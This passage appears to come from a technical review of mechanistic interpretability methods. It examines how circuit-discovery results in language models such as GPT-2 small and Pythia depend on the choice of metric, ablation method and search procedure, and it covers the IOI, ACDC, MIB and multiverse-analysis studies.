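Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a *circular analysis of knowledge*, in which a researcher tests a new idea against a weak alternative that leaves out something already known, and the known fact makes the new idea look successful. This form of circularity does not come from noise. Rubinov's example is a photograph of a duck throwing back its head, which from some angles looks like a skvader, the winged hare of Swedish folklore. A researcher who doesn't consider ducks can show that the picture fits a skvader better than a hare, and every new photograph of the duck will seem to confirm the finding.

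Rubinov proposes comparing the new idea with a *benchmark model* that includes all the important known facts but is otherwise random. He estimates that more than 3,000 studies in network neuroscience have this fault. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that this is more than half of the field's papers over a decade. The remedy is difficult to apply, and Rubinov admits that neuroscientists have no benchmark model even for vision.

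The film-review probes on BERT are a good example from interpretability, because researchers already knew that words like "terrible" carry sentiment. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* concerns a similar risk, that a feature separating high-reward from low-reward reasoning may only reflect whether the model finished its solution. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* also reused a dataset, but it handled this problem better by comparing its probe with classifiers that used only a prompt's length or its number of special characters. Those classifiers reached AUROCs of just 0.584 and 0.598.

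### Auditing two landmark papers

| | IOI circuit | ACDC on IOI | ACDC on repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for selection | More than 200 random pairs for each patching experiment, from 15 templates in two name orders | 50 sentences from one template | 40 passages of web text, 300 tokens each |
| Metric for selection | Logit difference | KL divergence or logit difference | Mainly KL divergence |
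| Main test | Logit difference on the same kind of sentences | Agreement with the published IOI circuit | KL divergence on held-out text |
| What the paper does not specify | Whether the final score used new sentences | How the team chose the threshold for the circuit it displays | Whether the test text was part of the 40 passages |

Wang and colleagues mention no held-out templates, but sampling noise matters little for effects as large as theirs. It is more of a problem that they used the same metric to choose heads and to test the circuit. Even so, the 87% faithfulness was not guaranteed, because they chose heads by patching particular paths, whereas the final test ablated everything outside the circuit at once. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score, came closer to the full model. Its logit difference was off by 0.1, compared with 0.46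 for the published circuit. Selecting for faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the simpler circuit, which the team considered less complete.

The team's best evidence comes from tests that differ from the selection step. When fed names directly, the name movers copied them correctly more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads that seemed to detect repeated names also attended to repeats in sequences of random tokens. The team then predicted that mentioning Mary a second time would make the model choose the wrong name more often. The model preferred the wrong name in 23% of such sentences, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John an extra time instead did not increase these errors. The team concedes that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

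They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Random sets showed little difference, but a search designed to find the worst cases found a set with a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore failed their hardest test, and they reported the failure.

Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC on IOI mainly by whether it recovered edges that human researchers had already identified. This is a reasonable test of whether the algorithm can automate their work. But agreement between the two circuits is weak evidence that either is right, because the human researchers had used similar patching experiments on the same model, and Conmy had worked on both papers. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the human circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

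ACDC's best-known result concerns prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a number above 17. ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. That run used one threshold and measured the difference in probability between right and wrong numbers. Across the range of thresholds, the same metric gave an AUROC of only 0.46 for telling the human-identified edges from the rest, while KL divergence gave 0.85. The paper does not explain why the team chose that threshold.

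## How far does a circuit's score depend on how it is scored?

The choice of metric strongly affected how well ACDC recovered the known edges on the task with dates. The faithfulness score of a fixed circuit also depends on choices like this.

### How to calculate a faithfulness score

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported is the IOI circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's. Many later studies first subtract a baseline, the score of the model with every component ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use this version:

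$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}$$

Here *m* is the metric, and "circuit" means the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the baseline. The score can be negative, and it can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same formula and also ablates the circuit itself to check that the score falls to the baseline.

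The following numbers are invented scores for one circuit under mean ablation and under *resampling*, which replaces each activation with its value from another prompt.

| Logit difference | Mean ablation | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Everything ablated | 0 | −1.5 |
| Circuit | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| **Faithfulness** | 3.0 / 3.5 = **0.86** | 3.4 / 5.0 = **0.68** |
| Faithfulness without subtracting the baseline | 0.86 | 0.54 |

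In this example, the averages contain no information about which name is right. The resampled activations come from prompts where the other name is right, so they push the model towards the wrong answer and lower the circuit's score. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who saw only the 0.86 would form a very different opinion of the circuit from one who saw only the 0.54.

### When metrics disagree

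The logit difference compares two answers, the probability covers only the right answer, and KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives the right answer, "Mary", a probability of 50% and "John" 2%, and that patching a head halves both and spreads the freed probability across all other words. KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.15, but the logit difference stays at 3.2. Whether the head matters for IOI depends on whether the task includes deciding to output a name.

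Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference because a head that boosts all names equally has no effect on it. They also found that probability can miss harmful heads, which work against the right answer. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", the original answer's average probability was only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which for harmful heads meant below −0.027. The logit difference detected one head that Wang and colleagues had identified as harmful, but that head's effect on probability was only −0.022.

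### Different corruptions point to different places

Zhang and Nanda showed early on that such details can change where a behaviour seems to be located. They re-examined a well-known claim that GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, recalls facts in its early-to-middle MLPs while processing the last token of the subject. The original researchers had added random noise to the embeddings of a subject like "The Eiffel Tower", then restored MLP activations to see which ones brought back the answer "Paris".

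When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the subject of the prompt, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. When they instead replaced the subject, the Eiffel Tower, with the Colosseum, the peak was no longer obvious. Across their settings, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping subjects did. With noise, the metric also changed which subject tokens seemed to matter more. The last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference. With swapped subjects, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22.

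Part of the original peak also came from restoring several neighbouring layers at once. In the original setting, restoring five layers together gave a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. This may be because the layers work together, but then the result describes the group, not any single layer.

On the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time across 500 prompts. When they corrupted the second "John", adding noise and swapping the name identified different heads, and both methods missed most of the three name movers. When they corrupted the two names in the opening clause, nearly every method found all three. All the detected heads belonged to the published circuit, so the main problem was missed heads. But noise also made one head that helps with the task look harmful.

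Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. The name movers normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name, but with noise they put only 0.26 on it and 0.21 on the wrong name. This is a good reason to prefer swapped names, although noise doesn't always exaggerate the results, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak.

### Rescoring published circuits

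Miller and colleagues kept the published IOI circuit fixed and changed only how they tested it:

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using averages | Lower (*p* = 0.00001 for nodes, not significant for edges) |
| Ablate at every token position, not just specific ones | Consistently lower |
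| Average over more three-name sentences | Rises steadily with the number of sentences |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by its edges and token positions but tested it by ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues think the test should match the definition. But ablating edges at specific positions, with activations replaced by their averages, gave a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit scored higher than the full model, as some of ACDC's circuits did.

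The order of averaging matters because the full model's logit difference is near zero on some prompts. Suppose that on one invented prompt the full model scores 4.0 and the circuit 3.0, or 75%, and on another the model scores 0.1 and the circuit 1.0, or 1,000%. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%, but averaging the two percentages gives 538%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, so the average can be good even if the circuit does not match the model on many prompts.

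Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two other circuits. One completes the documentation of a Python function, and its edge-level score was much better with averages than with resampling. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Under resampling it got 0% right, below the 33% expected from guessing, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport. Its discoverers only wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, so the 0% score doesn't refute their claim.

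### Is the ablation part of the task?

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts doesn't define a task until the researcher also specifies the ablation. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. At each position in a sequence of letters, the model outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". One edge carries each token's position to an attention head.

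Setting that edge to zero removes the positions and breaks the calculation, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Resampling replaces the positions with identical ones from another sequence, so nothing changes and the edge seems unnecessary. Conmy and colleagues had judged three discovery algorithms against the circuit defined by zero ablation, although all three use or approximate resampling. None fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the standard and applied all three algorithms to edges, each recovered it perfectly. The earlier failures were therefore partly due to a mismatch between two definitions of the circuit.

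This argument justifies some of the differences in scores, but not all. Zero ablation and resampling test different things about the model, but the number of sentences used to compute an average has little to do with what the model is supposed to do. Wang and colleagues used about seven sentences per template, and a larger set would have given a higher score.

### Can the score pick the better circuit?

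If changing the scoring method shifted every circuit's score by the same amount, researchers could still use faithfulness to compare circuits. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) credit Miller and colleagues with showing that a different ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. They overstate the earlier result, which came mostly from rescoring one circuit at a time.

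Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two circuits also behaves better on new prompts. They made variants of published circuits by swapping some components for others, keeping the size the same. For each pair of circuits, they compared behaviour on 100 new prompts, usually by how often each circuit gave the full model's answer. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on other prompts.

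On the task with dates, the worse variant had the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and in 53.4% with zero ablation, which is no better than chance. In the pairs that zero ablation ranked wrongly, the higher-scoring circuit's accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than the other's. But zero ablation isn't always the worst option. In comparisons between the published IOI circuit and its variants, faithfulness ranked 3.9% of pairs wrongly with zero ablation and 33.9% with mean ablation. Among circuits that four automatic methods had found, the worse one scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs with resampling.

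The behaviour test also used resampling, which gives resampling an advantage in this comparison. KL divergence and agreement on answers measure different things, so some disagreement is inevitable. Many of the errors under resampling were also small. Geng and colleagues attribute at least some errors to the ablation itself, because replacing signals outside the circuit also changes the inputs of the components inside it. They selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the original signals, and the ranking reversed in 96 cases.

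### A patch that opens an unused route

Researchers can also patch a single direction within a component's activations. *Distributed alignment search* finds such a direction by training it so that patching it changes the model's answer in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching the direction can change the answer this way even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

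Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives. Unit 1 copies the input but has no effect on the output, so it is *disconnected*. Unit 2 is always zero, but if it were active, the output would include twice its value, so it is *dormant*. Unit 3 copies the input and passes it to the output.

1. With an input of 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5.
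2. A researcher patches from the second run into the first, along a direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The sum of these two units was 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the patch has to add 4.
3. The patch splits the 4 evenly between them, which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Unit 1 supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the patch used that difference to activate unit 2, which normally does nothing. This made the patched direction seem to carry the input to the output, though it does not.

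Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They searched for a direction that carries information to the name movers about whether the right name came first or second. They tried one of the middle MLPs, although Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to IOI. This MLP expands its input to 3,072 numbers and then compresses these to 768, so at least three quarters of the 3,072 independent directions have no effect on its output.

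| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of the direction's effect, even though that part can't affect the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check, so the search can also find directions the model uses. Testing on new data would not have exposed the problem, because Makelov and colleagues had already used new names, objects and sentence templates.

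They also found such directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. This may explain why researchers can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these directions reflect how networks really represent information.

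Their main technical argument is that the check also rejects good directions. They applied the check to unit 3, the toy network's normal route. After they removed the disconnected part, patching 5 into 1 gave an output of 1.8, so only 20% of the effect remained.

However, that 20% depends on how Wu and colleagues scaled the direction. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and they patched along the shortened version. If they had restored it to its standard length, as the usual definition of patching requires, unit 3 would have kept its full effect. So would the illusory direction, because only one direction in this network reaches the output. The toy example therefore cannot show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the example's labels are artificial, because a change of coordinates can make the illusory direction look like the normal route.

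The objection about metrics is stronger. Wu and colleagues consider the search a failure because it switched only 4.2% of answers, while the method often reaches about 85% on other tasks. They point out that lowering a name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to one behaviour, so three of them with an effect this large could together switch the answer. Both points are reasonable, but they mean the same experiment counts as a misleading success if scored by logit difference and as a failure if scored by answers switched.

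Wu and colleagues also criticise the factual recall experiment for training each direction on one pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. This is circular and weakens that part of the evidence.

Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search and got almost the same results. Intervening in the residual stream switched about 70% of answers, and intervening in the MLP switched about 4%. The 46.7% does not show that this MLP normally supplies the model with information about which name came first.

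### Three strict tests

Instead of asking how high a circuit scores, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked whether it has the properties an ideal circuit should have:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts.
- **Independence.** With the circuit ablated, the remaining network's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
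- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should change the score more than removing a random edge that the researchers had added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits, compiled from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
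| Dates | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The synthetic circuits show that a circuit can pass all three tests. The two discovered circuits that passed any test came from very small transformers, while the two that failed all three came from GPT-2 small. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% in the date circuit without making either less faithful.

A circuit that fails a test may still be useful. The equivalence test counts wins regardless of their size, so a circuit that is slightly worse on every prompt would fail. A pass means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss one.

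They also ran easier tests against random circuits. The IOI and date circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But a circuit can easily beat random circuits of the same size, as all 75 circuits did in a study by Bayat Makou and colleagues.

The choice of ablation method again affected one result. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, ablating the whole model did less damage on IOI and dates than ablating only the circuit. This strange result disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros instead.

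### What a fixed scoring system settles

Mueller and colleagues created MIB so that researchers could compare methods under the same rules. It fixes the prompts, the corrupted version of each prompt, the ablation and the metric (logit difference). For the final evaluation, researchers submit their circuits to be scored on private test data, which for IOI includes new names and objects. This makes it much harder for researchers to choose a scoring method that favours their own circuits.

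MIB also separates two goals that researchers often confuse. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and computes two scores. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the average faithfulness across sizes (higher is better). The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 (lower is better). A method whose circuits always had a faithfulness of 1.3 would have a CPR of 1.3 and a CMD of 0.3. A method whose circuits always had a faithfulness of 0.9 would have a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1. The first method is therefore better by CPR, but the second is better by CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used MIB, suggests CPR for finding components that help with a task and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it.

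Researchers adapt their circuits to whichever score they want to improve. One competition entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), selected edges differently for CPR and CMD. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports that a rival method has a higher CPR than its own but does worse on CMD. It attributes most of the rival's CPR lead on MIB to circuits that score above 1.

Fixing the scoring rules doesn't show whether they favour certain methods, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of metric is perfect. Their benchmark, MIB, tests circuits by ablating with activations from corrupted prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it also used activations from corrupted prompts and 0.29 when it used average activations (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues expected this, partly because the first version is closer to the test. But in a small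 model they trained to have a known IOI circuit, the version with averages identified the true edges slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.73. This is only one small model, but it suggests that part of the large gap in CMD reflects similarity to the test rather than a better explanation.

Researchers can use a standard test and also report results under others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its main experiments replacing activations with averages instead of zero, because zero is an arbitrary value for an activation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for the backup heads in the IOI circuit using four kinds of replacement value. Across the four, ranking heads by ablating them one at a time gave AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.75, while the paper's own method gave 0.94 to 0.97.

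## Would two analysts find the same circuit?

A benchmark like MIB can standardize how researchers score a circuit, but they can still search for the circuit in many defensible ways. In August 2026, Mahale ran a multiverse analysis of GPT-2 small on the IOI task to test how much the choice of search method matters.

### Thousands of circuits for one task

Mahale published the analysis plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. One of the seven search objectives crashed in the published software. Mahale did not fix the bug, because the software was part of what the study was testing. That left 15,840 of the 18,480 planned specifications.

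Each specification scores all 32,491 edges, and a threshold rule then uses the chosen metric to pick a circuit size between 10 and 10,000 edges. For 8,279 specifications, no circuit met the rule. The other 7,561 produced 3,218 different circuits.

The *overlap* of two circuits is the number of edges they share, divided by the number that appear in either. The median pair had an overlap of 4%, and only 1% of pairs exceeded 80%. The mean was 14%, about 45 times what two random circuits of 200 edges (the median size) would have. That baseline is easy to beat because there are so many edges to choose from.

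Low overlap might not matter if all the circuits led to the same description of the model. Mahale therefore wrote a program that turns each circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The claim gives where in the model the circuit mainly lies and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed (large).

| Main layers | Size | Share of specifications | Share squared |
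|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Distributed | 41.09% | 0.1688 |
| Late | Sparse | 28.48% | 0.0811 |
| Late | Moderate | 8.69% | 0.0076 |
| Late | Distributed | 6.47% | 0.0042 |
| Early | Sparse | 6.31% | 0.0040 |
| Middle | Moderate | 3.74% | 0.0014 |
| Middle | Sparse | 3.56% | 0.0013 |
| Middle | Distributed | 1.19% | 0.0001 |
| Early | Moderate | 0.48% | 0.0000 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **0.2685** |

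The *flip rate* is the chance that two specifications picked at random give different claims. Squaring a claim's share gives the chance that both specifications produce that claim, so the squares add up to the chance that they agree:

$$F = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2 = 1 - 0.2685 = 0.7315$$

Mahale's formula samples specifications without replacement, which raises the result slightly, to 73.2%. If all nine claims were equally common, the result would be 88.9%.

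The two most common claims contradict each other. One attributes the behaviour to the early layers and the other to the late layers. If the second is right, an auditor who relied on the first would monitor the wrong layers.

Agreeing on a single choice does little to fix this. If every analyst used the same metric, the flip rate would still be 59.4%. With the same ablation it would be 70.1%, and with the same seed 73.1%. The seed determines which prompts the analyst samples, so sampling noise contributes almost nothing to the flip rate. The metric has the largest effect on the claim, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in circuit size, while the combination of ablation and corruption accounts for 79%. A standards body could therefore easily standardise the wrong choice if it went by circuit size.

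### How much of the disagreement is about size

Much of the 73% comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell to 27.5%, a bigger drop than standardising any of the planned choices produced. It was 27.1% when the claim was only about the layers. Both rates are still above the 20% threshold that Mahale had set in advance for calling a claim unstable.

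The 27% is mostly an average of two extremes. Pairs of 10-edge circuits and pairs of 10,000-edge circuits make up 89% of the same-size pairs. The 10-edge pairs gave different claims 45% of the time, and the 10,000-edge pairs never did. But agreement between 10,000-edge circuits means little, because each contains nearly a third of the model's connections and is bound to involve most of the components. At every size from 10 to 2,000 edges, the claims differed in 34% to 58% of pairs, so two analysts who agreed to look for a small circuit would still often disagree.

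Size also distorts the comparison with random circuits. Overall, claims from the discovered circuits were less consistent than claims from random circuits of matching sizes, with flip rates of 73.2% and 67.7%. When Mahale held size fixed, the order reversed, with flip rates of 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones, so the search methods do detect something about the model. But the discovered circuits are more consistent only up to 200 edges. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits are more consistent, because a random selection that large involves nearly every component and almost always gets the same description.

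Another weakness is that the threshold rule rejected 78% of the specifications that used sufficiency (how well the circuit works alone), but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness (how much damage removing the circuit does), so comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the surviving claims instead of the planned 25%. Mahale disclosed this imbalance before the main run. The boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed matter less, since the flip rate stayed between 70% and 77% when they were moved.

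The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a smaller repeat on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper came out.

### A rule for evidence filed under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation covering "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. The Act does not require circuits, but Mahale considers interpretability the obvious source for such documents and proposes a test of whether a claim is stable enough to include in them.

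A claim is *filable* at a tolerance α if the commonest claim's share of the specifications, π\*, is large enough:

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$$

A claim passes at a tolerance of 20% if at least 80% of specifications give it. On IOI, 41.1% of specifications gave the same claim, so it failed. Mahale also tried a much simpler statement, meant for a person affected by a decision, that had only two possible versions. It failed too, with 72.9% of specifications in agreement.

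To apply the rule, the provider lists every analysis choice, with a source for each option, and publishes the program that turns circuits into claims. It then runs the specifications and reports π\*, the flip rate and how many specifications it discarded. The rule is practical because the regulator never has to decide which ablation or metric is right.

But the provider draws up the list and could pad it, which is a weakness of any multiverse analysis. A provider could also score well with an empty claim. If it considered only circuits of 10,000 edges, it would get a perfect score on this task, even though claims made from random circuits of that size are just as consistent. A regulator could prevent this by also requiring the claim to be more consistent than the same claim made from random circuits.

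### Where the instability comes from

Mahale measured how much the results vary but not where in the process the variation begins. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first posted in October 2025 and later revised, breaks the process into stages.

A researcher can measure the effect of a single edge on a single prompt exactly, by patching the edge and comparing the output with the normal one. On GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. This spread reflects real differences in how much the edge matters from prompt to prompt, not measurement error.

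Exact measurement takes two runs of the model per edge and prompt, or about 65,000 runs for one prompt in GPT-2 small. Most researchers therefore use *edge attribution patching* (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge from gradients. The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes when an activation changes slightly, and EAP multiplies this rate by the full size of the patch. The estimate is good only if the rate stays steady over the whole patch. With EAP, the standard deviation across prompts was often larger than the mean.

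The researcher then averages over prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges. Averaging removes much of the noise. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. That is precise enough to identify a strong edge. But many edges can have scores close to the cut-off, and a small change in the averages changes which ones are kept.

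The team resampled each dataset 100 times and repeated the search to see how much the circuits changed. They used three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B).

| What changed between searches | Mean overlap | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 56% | 44% |
| Newly generated dataset | 79% | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 80% | 15% |

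The team tentatively suggests that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 80% across at least 100 resamples. The average here was well below that. The order of the rows is surprising, because a new dataset should bring at least as much sampling noise as a resampled one of the same size. The averages also cover different tasks, since the team did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the same problem by offering guarantees that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset.

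Changing the method had a larger effect than changing the data. On the task with dates, two variants of EAP gave circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that each disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts. One had 10 edges and the other 28, and they shared three, an overlap of 8.6%. The lowest overlap on IOI was 7.1%, or a single shared edge, but every IOI circuit in that comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so none was a good explanation.

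Unstable results don't prove that several circuits are equally correct. The team distinguishes instability, which better estimates or more data might reduce, from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Two analysts could disagree about a circuit's edges but still agree about the model if an unstable search keeps returning different circuits that all work in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues argued in June 2026 that this happens.

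The team used a copying task in which the model reads five random words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The rule is always the same, but the team varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control set. They drew three samples of each and searched for circuits with ACDC in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

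The circuits seemed to specialise. Circuits for the same frequency band overlapped 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points more than circuits for different bands. The share of a circuit's edges that appeared for all five sets of words fell from about 66% in the smallest model to 15% in the largest. A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude that the model uses a different mechanism to copy rare words.

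To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five sets and added the edges found for only one band. These extra edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. The team calls this *phantom specialisation*, a difference in structure without a matching difference in function. When they repeated the test with zeros or averages in place of resampled activations, the extra edges' small advantage on their own band was no longer significant, although these ablations badly damaged the circuits in the larger models.

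The edges that appeared in at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five sets was too strict. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges that met this requirement kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy by themselves.

Repeated searches on the same band showed the same pattern. In Pythia-1.4b, as few as 21% of edges appeared in the circuits from all three samples, yet circuits worked about as well on another sample's prompts as on the prompts used to find them.

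A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. The team therefore trained small transformers on a task where the first token determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules depended on different components, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This shows that the method can detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as different as copying and recall.

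The team also found that a lenient scoring method can hide how incomplete a circuit is. *Edge-level* scoring keeps only the connections, or edges, that the search selected. *Source-level* scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. For the edges common to all five sets in Pythia-1.4b, accuracy was 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70m the difference was 22 points. An analyst who scored at source level would think the common edges were nearly the whole mechanism, while one who scored at edge level would see that they barely work alone.

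### Are the circuits interchangeable?

Mahale anticipated the objection that different circuits might be equivalent, and checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right and wrong. The paired circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, only slightly more than expected by chance, so Mahale concludes that they are not interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their own circuits are interchangeable, partly because pairs agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in models above 70 million parameters.

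*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance. If two circuits agree on a share $p_o$ of prompts and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance, then:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two circuits each answer 95% of prompts correctly but make unrelated mistakes. Both are right on 90.25% of prompts and both are wrong on 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. Kappa is 0 because this is the agreement expected by chance.

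The same arithmetic applies to the 78% to 93% agreement. The circuits' average accuracy in those four models was between 88% and 96%, so they would agree 79% to 93% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. An appendix to the paper reports kappa, which is near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. Both studies report kappa, and their kappa results differ much less than their conclusions do.

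| | Mahale | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
| Main task | IOI | Copying random words |
| What varied | Search objective, ablation, corruption, metric, threshold, prompts | Word frequency and prompts |
| Search method | Gradient-based (EAP and relatives) | ACDC |
| Circuit size | 10 to 10,000 edges | About 390 to 4,000 edges |
| Circuit accuracy | 51% to 95%, depending on size | 80% to 97% above 70M parameters |
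| Overlap | Median 4%, mean 14% | Averages from 37% to 79% |
| Raw agreement | 60% | 78% to 93% above 70M parameters |
| Kappa | 0.015 | Near 0 (same band), 0.15 to 0.27 (different bands) |

The studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, so they showed that one analyst can get equally good circuits from different data, but not what a second analyst with another method would find.

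Mahale did vary the method, but many of the resulting circuits hardly work. A third of them have only 10 edges, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51%. If a correct answer means preferring the right name to the other one, that is chance level, and there is no reason to expect two circuits performing at chance to agree. The search method may be part of the problem. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a gradient-based method at the size of their ACDC circuits, its circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models, while the ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99%. However, kappa in Mahale's study never rose above 0.047, even at sizes where accuracy reached 95%.

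"Interchangeable" can mean that two circuits are equally accurate on average, or that their answers match on every prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues have good evidence for equal accuracy. Neither study shows that different circuits fail on the same prompts. This gap would matter to an auditor using a circuit to predict when a model will misbehave, because two equally accurate circuits could predict misbehavior on different prompts.

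The next step would be to run both kinds of search on both tasks and keep only circuits of similar size and high accuracy. Researchers could then score them all with the same ablation on the same prompts, including many that the full model gets wrong. Circuits that capture the model's mechanism should repeat its mistakes. If circuits found by different methods repeat them, the disagreement about edges is mostly harmless. If they make unrelated mistakes, at least some of them leave out part of what the model does. Comparing the logit difference on each prompt would also help, since scoring answers only as right or wrong discards most of the information.

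### Can separate parts of a model each be enough?

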